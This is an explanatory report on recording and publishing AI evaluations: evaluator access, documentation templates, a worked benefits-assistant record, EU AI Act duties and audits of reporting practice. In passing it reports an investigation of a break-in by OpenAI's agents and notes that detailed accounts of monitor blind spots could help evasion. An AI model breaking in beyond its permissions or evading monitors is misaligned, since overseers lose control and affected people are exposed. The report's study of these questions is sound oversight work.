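Anthropic argues that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors, and that other details, such as how it trains its models, are commercially sensitive. It therefore shows evaluators information that it withholds from the public. In October it began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

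METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported the first results under that arrangement. It drew on far more internal evidence than the misalignment review, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose the existence of the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

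METR could still state conclusions that were inconvenient for Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Cotra worked on METR's investigation of a break-in by OpenAI's agents. She argues that outside scientists may have to trust evaluators not to lie, but shouldn't have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions. When evidence is published, outsiders can also spot a careless or overly friendly evaluator, and companies can copy each other's safety methods. Cotra accepts limits on publication, and notes that METR's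 report on the break-in described its methods but left out its prompts.

How much to publish depends on the detail. Publishing a faster training method could help a competitor build more capable models, and publishing a precise account of what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. The monitor's overall failure rate is less dangerous to publish, and readers need it to judge the company's claims. For anything left out, the record should state what type of evidence it is, why it was withheld and who has seen it. An outside evaluator should also say whether the missing evidence makes the system look better or worse, as METR did for Anthropic's monitoring.

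## What does a complete record look like?

A city that wants to document its test of a benefits assistant can use templates that researchers and standards bodies have published for several parts of the job. Most of these templates build on older documents from computer science and medicine.

### Datasheets, model cards and medical checklists

Some of those older documents describe a product. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, modeled on the sheets that come with electronic components. A datasheet records why a dataset's creators made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, and what people should and shouldn't use it for. A year later Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, which give a model's intended uses and its performance for different groups of people. AI companies now publish model cards or "system cards" with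 most major releases.

Others are checklists for reporting a study. Medical journals have used one called CONSORT for clinical trials since the 1990s. TRIPOD (2015) is for studies of models that predict a diagnosis or an outcome, and its 2024 update, TRIPOD+AI, has 27 items and covers machine learning. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) describes the checklist that the NeurIPS conference introduced in 2019 as perhaps the most successful within machine learning. In 2024, a group of 19 researchers, including Kapoor and Narayanan, published REFORMS, a checklist for any science that uses machine learning. Its 32 questions range from the study's goals, through data quality and leakage, to how far the findings generalise.

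None of these is well suited to recording an AI test. A model card reports performance figures but has no structured place to explain how the testers got them or what they assumed, as Bordes, Ross and colleagues (2025) point out in *Eval Factsheets*. The checklists cover method, but they were designed for research papers, which describe one finished study, whereas the city's assistant will change with every release.

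### What the current templates cover

Five newer templates fill parts of this gap. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) sets out NIST's draft forms for datasets and models, numbered AI 300-1. STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, is a standard for the test results in AI companies' model reports. Bordes and colleagues offer a 27-item questionnaire about an evaluation method. *BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Daly and colleagues, 2024) provides a similar template for a single benchmark. The newest, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), combines information about a benchmark, a model and a test run.

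| Template | What one completed form describes | Main gap for a TEVV record |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 300-1 (draft) | A dataset or model, from its origin to its retirement | No field for construct validity, and nothing on whole systems |
| STREAM | The tests in one model report | Nothing on the testers' interests |
| Eval Factsheets | A method of testing, which many models can share | Nothing on the particular system a buyer is considering |
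| BenchmarkCards | A benchmark, including the uses its makers advise against | Nothing on a particular test run |
| Evaluation Cards | A published score and its background | Planning decisions, such as pilot runs, go in linked documents |

NIST's draft has seven main fields for a dataset and eight for a model, but only the field that identifies the dataset or model is mandatory, so a document with little more than a model's name and version could conform. The draft also contains stricter "default profiles", which divide each field into smaller ones. Even there, NIST only recommends reporting a model's test results, so a provider can leave them all out and still conform, and it treats confidence intervals as optional. The profile for datasets is more demanding, because if a dataset has an intended task, its provider must describe how it checked that the data were suitable for that task.

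NIST's forms also cover only the model, while the assistant that residents use combines a model with the city's rule documents, a search tool and a filter on the answers. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, objected to this limit when NIST published an outline in 2025. It argued that many of the most significant risks come from the way such parts interact, and that several research frameworks for documenting whole systems already exist, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. NIST kept the limit in July 2026 because it considers the practice of documenting whole systems less mature. The city can use NIST's form for the model it bought, but it will have to describe the rest in its own way.

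STREAM is stricter about interpretation. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, but most of its 28 criteria would suit any benchmark. For each test, a report should state which scores would show that the model has or lacks a worrying ability, and whether the testers set those thresholds in advance. In one of STREAM's examples, undergraduates score 60% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. A model that scores lower almost certainly lacks expert skill, but a higher score is only minor evidence of that skill because the test is easier than real laboratory work.

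STREAM also asks for any notable disagreements about what the results mean. Reviewers give each criterion one point, half a point or nothing. The total measures only how well a company reports its tests, and McCaslin and colleagues accept that a report on badly flawed tests could get full marks.

Reuel and colleagues took a broader approach. They extracted 730 recommendations from 52 papers and arranged them in five stages: design, preparation, execution, the later life of the test and its data, and publication. They also give every score a path with up to five levels, from a family of benchmarks to the metric. Suppose someone reports that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH. The path for that score is

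MATH family → Artificial Analysis → MATH-500 → advanced mathematics → accuracy.

A reader can now see that the score covers only the advanced problems in a smaller version of MATH, and that it comes from results collected by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For the city's assistant, a path would show that 70% is the score on only the test's non-English questions. It would distinguish the headline 90% from the reweighted 82.5% only if the city listed plain and weighted accuracy as separate metrics.

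Software fills in most of an Evaluation Card from existing sources, because people have rarely kept up with forms they must complete by hand. But software can only collect what someone has published, and when Reuel and colleagues applied the cards to public results, nearly all the results lacked settings needed to repeat the test. The cards also flag scores from different sources that are more than 5% apart, however small the test, although a gap of that size could easily be chance on a test with 100 questions.

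### Ten fields and the reasons for them

Together, the templates and the gaps between them suggest ten fields:

- *Claim and intended use.* A score can be good enough for one decision and irrelevant to another.
- *Construct and validity argument.* Two tests of "reasoning" can measure different abilities, and readers can't object to a definition they haven't seen.
- *Data.* Readers need to judge whether the test questions resemble the ones the system will get.
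- *Protocol.* The same model can score differently with other prompts, settings, tools or graders.
- *Analysis.* Without an interval and a plan made in advance, a good result may be luck or selection.
- *Trustworthiness characteristics tested and untested.* If a record doesn't mention privacy, many readers will assume the system passed.
- *Interests and independence.* The testers decide what to submit and publish, so readers should know what they stood to gain.
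- *Limits.* The people who ran the test usually know its weak points better than anyone else does.
- *Version and date.* The supplier may have changed the system since the test.
- *Conditions for retesting.* Unless someone decides in advance when a result expires, people will go on quoting it.

NIST's draft is the best source of detailed questions about data, versions and maintenance, and STREAM is the best source for grading, baselines and thresholds. Eval Factsheets is more useful for the validity argument because it lists ways to check it, such as running the test on systems already known to be good or bad. The templates cover the testers' interests indirectly at best, for example through a funding field. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation and industry department (ISED), includes potential conflicts of interest among its minimum disclosures. ISED also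 thinks the amount of disclosure should depend on a system's risks, so a tool that sorts the city's photo archive might need only a line for each field.

### The city's completed record

Here are seven of the ten fields, filled in for the benefits assistant. All the details are invented.

| Field | The city's entry |
|---|---|
| Claim and intended use | "Residents can use the assistant without a caseworker for questions about housing, food and child benefits. It is not for appeals. On 1 September we set a minimum of 80% correct answers in English and 80% in other languages." |
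| Construct and validity argument | "An answer is correct if it matches the current rules and leaves out nothing that could cost the resident a benefit. We assume that future questions will resemble past ones, and that residents will understand a correct answer. The second assumption is the weaker one. In a month's trial with 200 residents, a fifth misunderstood advice about deadlines." |
| Protocol | "We put each question once to the public website, with its normal settings and no follow-up messages. An AI judge compared the answers with a caseworker's (version and instructions in Annex B). Caseworkers then read 50 of the answers it had marked right and all 25 it had marked wrong." |
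| Analysis | "The assistant got 95% right in English and 70% in other languages (95% interval, 57% to 83%). Weighted by expected use, that is 82.5%, plus or minus 6.5 points. We chose the weights before the test. The result in English meets our minimum. The result in other languages does not, although its interval includes 80%." |
| Trustworthiness characteristics | "Tested: accuracy, differences between languages, and privacy (staff spent a day trying to extract other people's details and failed). Partly tested: safety (4 of the 25 wrong answers could have cost someone a benefit). Not tested: consistency between runs, security against tampering, explanations, and whether residents realise that software is answering. We did not test accuracy for undocumented residents, because a list of them could put them at risk." |
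| Version and date | "Release 3.2, with the city's rule documents of 1 October 2026. Main test: 12 to 14 October. This is version 1.1 of the record, which adds the trial with residents (20 November)." |
| Conditions for retesting | "A new release, a changed benefit rule, a shift of more than 5 percentage points in a language's share of use, or a wrong answer that costs a resident a benefit. Otherwise, every six months." |

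The record has its own version number because the city may need to correct or extend it while the assistant stays the same. NIST's default profiles require one for this reason.

On this evidence, the city might let residents use the assistant on their own in English, except for questions about deadlines, and have caseworkers check its answers in other languages.

The other three fields are easy to fill with words that sound informative but aren't. For example, in a sample card for BBQ, a test of social bias in question answering, Sokol and colleagues list "Deploying models without addressing biases" under "out-of-scope uses", which doesn't help readers work out what a BBQ score cannot support. Bordes and colleagues provide a much more useful sample factsheet for HumanEval, in which they warn against using the benchmark to judge production code, because it has no tests for style, documentation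 or security.

For the benefits assistant, the contrast could look like this:

| Field | Weak entry | Good entry |
|---|---|---|
| Data | "We used 250 representative questions from residents in several languages." | "We took 200 English questions from the city's web form, after staff had dropped any they could not understand, and 50 professional translations of others. None are in Somali, the language of about 10% of residents' questions. The supplier had adjusted the assistant using 3,000 messages from our archive, so we removed everyone who wrote them from the test." |
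| Interests and independence | "An independent team evaluated the assistant." | "The city's digital office paid for the test and ran it. The same office chose the supplier, and its director approved this record. The supplier submitted one release and did not see the questions. It read a draft of this record, and we changed two sentences at its request (Annex C)." |
| Limits | "Like all AI systems, the assistant can make mistakes." | "Of the 50 answers marked right that caseworkers read, 3 were wrong, so our accuracy figures are probably too high. Translated questions are tidier than real ones. Accuracy on 60 newly written questions was 3 points lower (interval, 12 lower to 6 higher), so we cannot rule out contamination. No caseworkers were free to take the test. Our only comparison is an assistant that gives everyone the same reply, which scored 4%." |

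The weak entries may be true, but they leave out things a reader would want to know. For example, the digital office may be independent of the supplier, but it also chose the supplier and would be embarrassed by a bad result. The good entry for limits follows STREAM's rule that a report without a human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison. A constant reply is a very weak comparison, and saying so lets readers discount it.

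### How much detail, and for whom?

The city could easily extend this record to a hundred pages, but a longer record would not always be better. Amironesei and Dunietz describe several conflicts between detail and an organisation's other goals.

Detail can make a record harder to understand. A resident may want two sentences, while a statistician wants the result for every question. NIST's draft suggests writing separate versions, or using a structure that lets readers skip what they don't need, but someone has to keep every extra version correct. Evaluation Cards reduce that work by showing the same data in two ways. The research view lists the missing settings, and the summary view states in plain words that nobody documented how the testers prompted the model.

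A longer record is also harder to keep up to date. If the city copied income limits into its record, it would have to revise the text whenever a limit changed. It would be better to keep the limits in a dated answer key and cite the key's version.

The templates differ on how much one document should hold. STREAM gives no credit for information that appears only somewhere else, such as in the benchmark's original paper, because readers may miss it. Bordes and colleagues prefer to let many model cards refer to one factsheet, which saves work and avoids inconsistent copies. A reasonable compromise is to put anything that would change a reader's interpretation of the score in the main record and link to the rest. The main record should therefore say that the Somali questions are missing, while the judge's full instructions can go in an annex.

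Keeping a record during the work is more accurate than reconstructing it at the end, but it also interrupts the work. NIST's draft recommends partial records at milestones, with one person coordinating and each specialist describing their own part. The city might write half a page when it sets the minimum, another when it picks the questions and a third after the test. The date on the first entry would also be evidence that the city set the minimum before it had the result.

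Confidentiality is the hardest conflict because the same detail can help an honest reader and harm someone else. BSA (2025), a trade association of software companies, asked NIST for tiers of documentation and better protection of proprietary information. In its draft, NIST expects internal records to be fuller than public ones and tells organisations to leave private and proprietary information out of the public version.

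For the city, the public version could contain all ten entries, the annexes and about 20 sample questions, reworded so that nobody can recognise the resident who asked. It should also list what the city has withheld and why. The internal version would add:

- all 250 questions, the answer key, and every answer with its mark;
- the trial runs and any results the city discarded, with reasons;
- the prompts that staff used when they tried to extract personal details;
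- the questionnaires from the 200 residents;
- the supplier's confidential account of how it built the assistant.

The 70% score and the four dangerous answers should be public. They are embarrassing, but publishing them doesn't expose anyone's data or help an attacker.

Outsiders still need some assurance about the internal version. STREAM recommends that a company show hazardous details to an independent third party and print that party's statement in the public report. The city could ask its auditor to read the internal record and confirm, for example, that runs were discarded because of technical faults and not because their results were disappointing.

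Deciding what to share with the supplier is harder. ISED says that developers may need detailed findings to fix a system, but that they can also use released test questions to generate similar training data. If the city gives the supplier the 25 questions the assistant got wrong, the city should replace them before it tests the next release.

### Two claims about the assistant

The completed record supports the claim that Release 3.2 probably gives correct answers to at least 80% of English questions like those on the city's web form. The assistant scored 95% on 200 such questions. If the AI judge wrongly passed 6% of the answers it marked right, as it did in the caseworkers' sample, the true figure would be about 89%, still well above the 80% minimum.

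The record does not support a claim the supplier might want to advertise: "The assistant answers 90% of residents' questions correctly, so they no longer need a caseworker." The figure for the expected mix of languages is 82.5%, which leaves out Somali and is probably about 5 points too high because of the judge's mistakes. The city has no figures for how well caseworkers answer the same questions. In the trial, some residents misunderstood correct advice about deadlines.

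## Who requires these records, and how well are they kept?

Whether the city has to write its record depends on where it is and what its assistant does. In the United States, it could follow the AI RMF or ignore it. In the European Union, the AI Act makes some test records compulsory, but legislators have postponed many of those duties. This was the position in December 2026:

| Rules | Whom they cover | Status |
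|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Companies that supply models usable for many tasks | Binding since 2 August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Suppliers of systems for listed uses, such as deciding who gets benefits | Binding from 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk products | Suppliers of AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices | Binding from 2 August 2028 |
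| EU Code of Practice | Suppliers of general-purpose models that sign it | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation | Voluntary, unless a contract requires it |
| NIST AI RMF | Any organisation | Voluntary |
| US quality rules for medical devices | Device manufacturers | Binding |

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The city's assistant would probably not count as high-risk because it only answers questions, but it would if the city used it to decide who qualifies for a benefit. The hospital's message sorter could also count, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes sorting emergency patients.

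*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a July 2026 amending law from the European Parliament and Council, set the new dates. The duties for listed uses would otherwise have applied from August 2026. Legislators said they delayed the duties mainly because the technical standards and the national bodies that will check compliance were late. A system already in use before the new dates is exempt unless its design changes significantly, which gives suppliers a reason to launch early and avoid significant redesigns. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

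The European Commission's *Article 10*, on data, is the part of the Act closest to MAP 2.3. Suppliers must assess whether the data they need are available, sufficient and suitable. Test data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible for the intended purpose, and must reflect the setting where people will use the system. Suppliers must also state their assumptions about what the data measure and represent. Under that rule, the developer of the hospital algorithm that predicted spending would have had to write down the assumption that spending represented need. The article gives no numerical threshold for "sufficiently representative", so suppliers have to justify their own.

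The amending law also makes it easier to compare groups by letting suppliers and users of AI systems process sensitive personal data, such as health or ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must record why other data would not be sufficient. The law allows but does not require such checks for systems outside the high-risk category.

The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what the technical documentation must contain. It includes:

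- the validation and testing procedures, and the main characteristics of the data;
- the metrics, with an account of why they are appropriate for this system;
- accuracy for the specific groups on whom the supplier intends people to use the system;
- test logs, and test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed.

A supplier could satisfy this list and still leave out several things the city included, because the annex does not mention confidence intervals, the number of runs, or who paid for the test. The documentation goes to the authorities and the bodies that certify products, not to the public.

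Buyers get less information under the European Commission's *Article 15*, which requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the article does not define that level. Instead, the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) try to support this work in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* by connecting the Act's legal terms with machine learning research.

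Standards are supposed to fill in the details. Once the EU publishes a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, a supplier that follows the standard will benefit from a "presumption of conformity", as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains. This means authorities will assume the supplier meets the duties the standard covers, unless they find otherwise. Much of what "appropriate" and "sufficiently representative" mean in practice will therefore depend on the standards.

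Under the amending law, if a company turns another supplier's ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the original supplier must hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. Suppliers can avoid this duty by clearly stating in advance that their system may not be turned into a high-risk one, and many may do so. Small and medium-sized firms, and some slightly larger ones, will be able to use a simplified documentation form that the Commission must produce.

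### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The Act already covers the model inside the city's assistant. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the model's supplier to document how it was trained and tested, including the evaluation results, and to show this record to the authorities on request. The supplier must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. Suppliers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models.

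*Annex XI*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires suppliers of systemic-risk models to describe their evaluation strategies in detail, including the criteria, the metrics and how they identified limitations. For other models, it mainly requires information about the test data, such as their origin, number and selection.

A supplier can show that it meets these duties by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. Its Safety and Security chapter covers systemic-risk models, and Appendix 3 of that chapter sets three scientific standards for their evaluations:

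| Standard | Meaning | A fault that would breach it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The result is accurate within the test setting and free of serious faults in method. | The model trained on the test questions. |
| External validity | The result is a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test. | The test uses tidy translations, but real users mix languages and make spelling mistakes. |
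| Reproducibility | The same data, code and conditions give consistent results. | Nobody recorded the prompts. |

Construct validity is not a separate standard, but a test that measures the wrong ability would presumably fail on external validity. The three standards match three of the four aims that Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) proposed for EU evaluations, which had no standards at the time. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) gives practical advice on meeting the same three standards, arranged by stage from design to documentation.

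The appendix also covers elicitation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), it requires testers to use methods good enough to avoid underestimating the model, and to match the abilities of the people who might misuse it. A company therefore can't run a dangerous-capability test with a weak scaffold and present the low score as evidence that the model is safe.

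Signatories must also bring in qualified outside evaluators and give them adequate access. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) notes that a company may skip this step if its model is already proven comparably safe, or if it can't find evaluators after "reasonable efforts". The second exception could become important because few organisations have the expertise to do this work.

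Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the companies that signed the Code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Companies that don't sign can show compliance in other ways. Since August, the European Commission has been able to investigate and penalise suppliers. It says its AI Office, which supervises these models, still prefers to begin with technical discussions. Those discussions and most of the documents are confidential, so outsiders can't yet tell how well the companies' records meet the three standards.

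### International standards, and an older rule for medical devices

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the main international standard for managing AI. It sets requirements for an organisation's policies and procedures, and an outside body can certify that the organisation meets them. The certificate covers the management system, so a certified company can still sell a message sorter that misses urgent messages.

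NIST has published a table that matches the AI RMF to a late draft of the standard. It lists eight controls for MAP 2.3. Five cover the acquisition, quality, provenance and preparation of data and its use in development. The other three cover responsible design processes, technical documentation, and verification and validation. None of the eight titles mentions construct validation, so an organisation that relies on certification to satisfy MAP 2.3 should check separately that someone has defined what its tests measure.

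ISO and IEC are developing more specific guidance on testing in the 42119 series, which includes parts on verification and validation and on red teaming. The documents describe testing methods, and following them is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

The rules for medical devices are more mature. US manufacturers have had to validate their designs since the 1990s, and since February 2026 the US rules have incorporated ISO 13485, the international quality standard for devices. It requires manufacturers to document a validation plan that includes the methods, the acceptance criteria and, where appropriate, statistical techniques and a rationale for the sample size. Annex IV of the AI Act doesn't explicitly require that rationale. Such a requirement would have made the hospital explain, before testing, why it thought 100 urgent messages were enough.

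### An audit of 102,000 published results

The largest survey of public test records comes from Reuel and colleagues, who applied their Evaluation Cards to about 102,000 results from 30 organisations. The results cover 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Three findings stand out:

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Combinations of model, benchmark and metric that lack a basic setting needed to repeat the test | 96.5% |
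| Median completeness of a benchmark's documentation | 10.7% |
| Pairs of model and benchmark that only one party has reported | 98.2% |

These figures are so extreme that it is worth checking what each one measures.

Software flagged 48,698 of 50,461 combinations (96.5%) because at least one required setting was missing. The required settings were the temperature and the maximum length of an answer. Tests of agents also needed the name of the testing software, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. The maximum length was missing in 95.6% of cases and the temperature in 93.9%. For agents, the plan and the limits were missing every time.

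The check is lenient because a result can pass without its prompts, hardware or random seed. It is also too strict for some multiple-choice tests, which compare the probabilities the model assigns to each option without generating text. The two settings don't apply to these tests, but the software would still count the settings as missing.

The 10.7% comes from a list of 28 fields. If *s*(*f*) is the share of field *f* that someone has filled in, a benchmark's completeness is

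*C* = [*s*(1) + *s*(2) + … + *s*(28)] / 28.

A benchmark scores 10.7%, the median, when three of its 28 fields are filled in. Much of the information comes from separate benchmark cards, which software generates from papers and websites, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. Among the 118 benchmarks with GPT-5 results, the 64 with cards scored 93% and the rest scored 11%. Since two thirds of all benchmarks had no card, the median benchmark was almost certainly one of them. The 10.7% therefore mostly reflects missing cards, and the typical benchmark may be well documented in a paper that the software never processed.

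Even a card with a high score can omit the most important facts. The software that generates the cards checks whether the information is accurate but not whether it is comprehensive, so a field with gaps can still count as complete.

Only one party had published a score for 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark, so readers usually have no second score to compare it with. That party was often an outside tester rather than the developer. Outside testers supplied 87% of the GPT-5 results, for example. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of the results on agent benchmarks, 12.5% on general benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks.

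### How much might the audit have missed?

The audit can only count what its software collected from a community database, public leaderboards and direct contributions. Leaderboards often publish a score without its settings, even if the original report included them. In 180 pairs that both a developer and an outsider had reported, the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers' entries contained none. Developers may well disclose less, but a figure of exactly zero suggests that the software also missed settings they had published elsewhere.

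Errors also arise because the same benchmark can appear under several names. The software matched 77.4% of benchmarks correctly in a check of 200 names. If it treats one benchmark as two, it will miss cases where two parties used the same benchmark.

If the software must match both names correctly to connect two reports, and its errors are independent, it would find roughly 60% of the true connections (0.774² ≈ 0.60). Correcting for the missed connections would raise the share of pairs with more than one source from 1.8% to about 3%. Even then, few results would have a second source, though results that never entered the database could change that conclusion.

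Disagreements between sources are also hard to interpret. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported comparable scores, the highest and lowest differed by more than 5% of the scale. GPT-5's scores on MATH-500 ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, one organisation reported 20.9% for "Llama 3.2" and another reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of different sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models, but the records are too incomplete for readers to tell.

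Reuel and colleagues' findings are therefore good evidence of what a reader can find in public databases, but weaker evidence of what testers wrote down. A buyer comparing models may only need the databases, but a regulator with access to a company's files could find very different documentation.

### Are companies becoming more transparent?

A different kind of survey suggests that voluntary disclosure can decline. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on what they reveal about their main models, including training data, evaluations and effects on society. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

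Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. The 2025 edition had new questions and included new companies, so the two averages aren't fully comparable. The gap between IBM and the lowest scorers is more informative, because those companies were scored on the same questions in the same year. IBM's example shows that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business, although IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may value documentation more than the public does.

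The index and the audit also measure different things, and neither measures how good the tests were. A company could score well on the index by describing its data and policies, even if readers of a leaderboard couldn't find the temperature setting used to produce the scores.

### Do checklists and model cards change anything?

The best evidence on reporting checklists comes from biology. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance with the ARRIVE guidelines* (Hair, Macleod and Sena, 2019) reports a trial at the journal *PLOS ONE* using ARRIVE, a checklist for research on animals. The journal asked for a completed checklist for a randomly chosen half of the 1,689 manuscripts in the trial.

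Asking for the form made almost no difference. No paper in either group reported everything on the list. The share of papers that described how the animals were kept rose from 52% to 74%, but no other item clearly improved. The journal did not check the papers against the form.

The *Nature* journals adopted a stronger policy, which had a larger effect. In 2013 they introduced a checklist for life sciences research, and their editors followed it up with authors. The NPQIP Collaborative group (2019), in *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research improve reporting?*, compared animal studies from before and after the change. They looked for four measures against bias: random assignment, blinding, a sample size calculation and an account of excluded animals. The share of papers that reported on every relevant measure rose from zero to about one in six. It stayed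 below 1% in similar papers from other publishers.

This was not a randomised trial, so other changes at the *Nature* journals may have contributed to the result. But the comparison with other publishers makes a general trend an unlikely explanation. The result is modest, since about five papers in six still fell short.

There is less evidence on AI documentation. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI*, studied model cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Developers filled in the sections on evaluation and limitations much less often than those on training. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and found that adding the cards was moderately associated with more downloads. This could encourage developers to write cards, but it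 doesn't show that users chose better models or used them more safely.

Better reporting is also only a step towards better tests. The clearest evidence that a record changes results, and not just descriptions of them, is that fewer heart trials reported positive results after researchers had to register their main measure in advance. Unlike a form completed at the end, registration prevented researchers from choosing their main measure after seeing the results.

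### The box-ticking objection

Critics worry that once a record becomes compulsory, organisations will complete it without changing anything else. Surgical safety checklists are an example. In a study of eight hospitals around the world, deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when teams began using a checklist. Ontario then made such checklists standard. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared death rates at 101 hospitals before and after the checklists were introduced. The rate fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although the hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation.

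The Ontario result shows that a high rate of reported compliance is poor evidence of benefit. It doesn't prove that the checklist was useless there, because the confidence interval includes a reduction of up to about a fifth in the odds of death, and surgery in Ontario was already safer than in the earlier study.

Something similar could happen with AI records. Reuel and colleagues warn that developers may present a complete Evaluation Card as proof of a rigorous test, so they don't award grades or pass marks. A high completeness score might even do harm if a buyer stopped asking questions because of it. Paperwork also takes time that a small team could spend on a better test.

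One reply is that even a record kept grudgingly gives others something to check, as long as the form requires verifiable facts, such as who paid for the test. Lying about these facts is riskier when a named person has signed and dated the report, as Annex IV requires.

The other reply is that box-ticking happens mainly because nobody checks the forms. This fits the evidence from journals, where a form had little effect when nobody checked it and more when editors enforced it. It also fits the audits of face analysis software, where the companies named in the first study did much better in the second than two companies the first had not covered. But being named in public is a different pressure from filling in a form, and the two groups of companies may have differed in other ways.

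Under the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, suppliers will assess their own compliance for most of the listed uses, and an authority may never open the documentation unless it has a reason to ask for it. This is a weakness, because a supplier that expects no one to read its records has little reason to write them carefully. Authorities could change that expectation cheaply by requesting a random sample of records each year and repeating one test from each.
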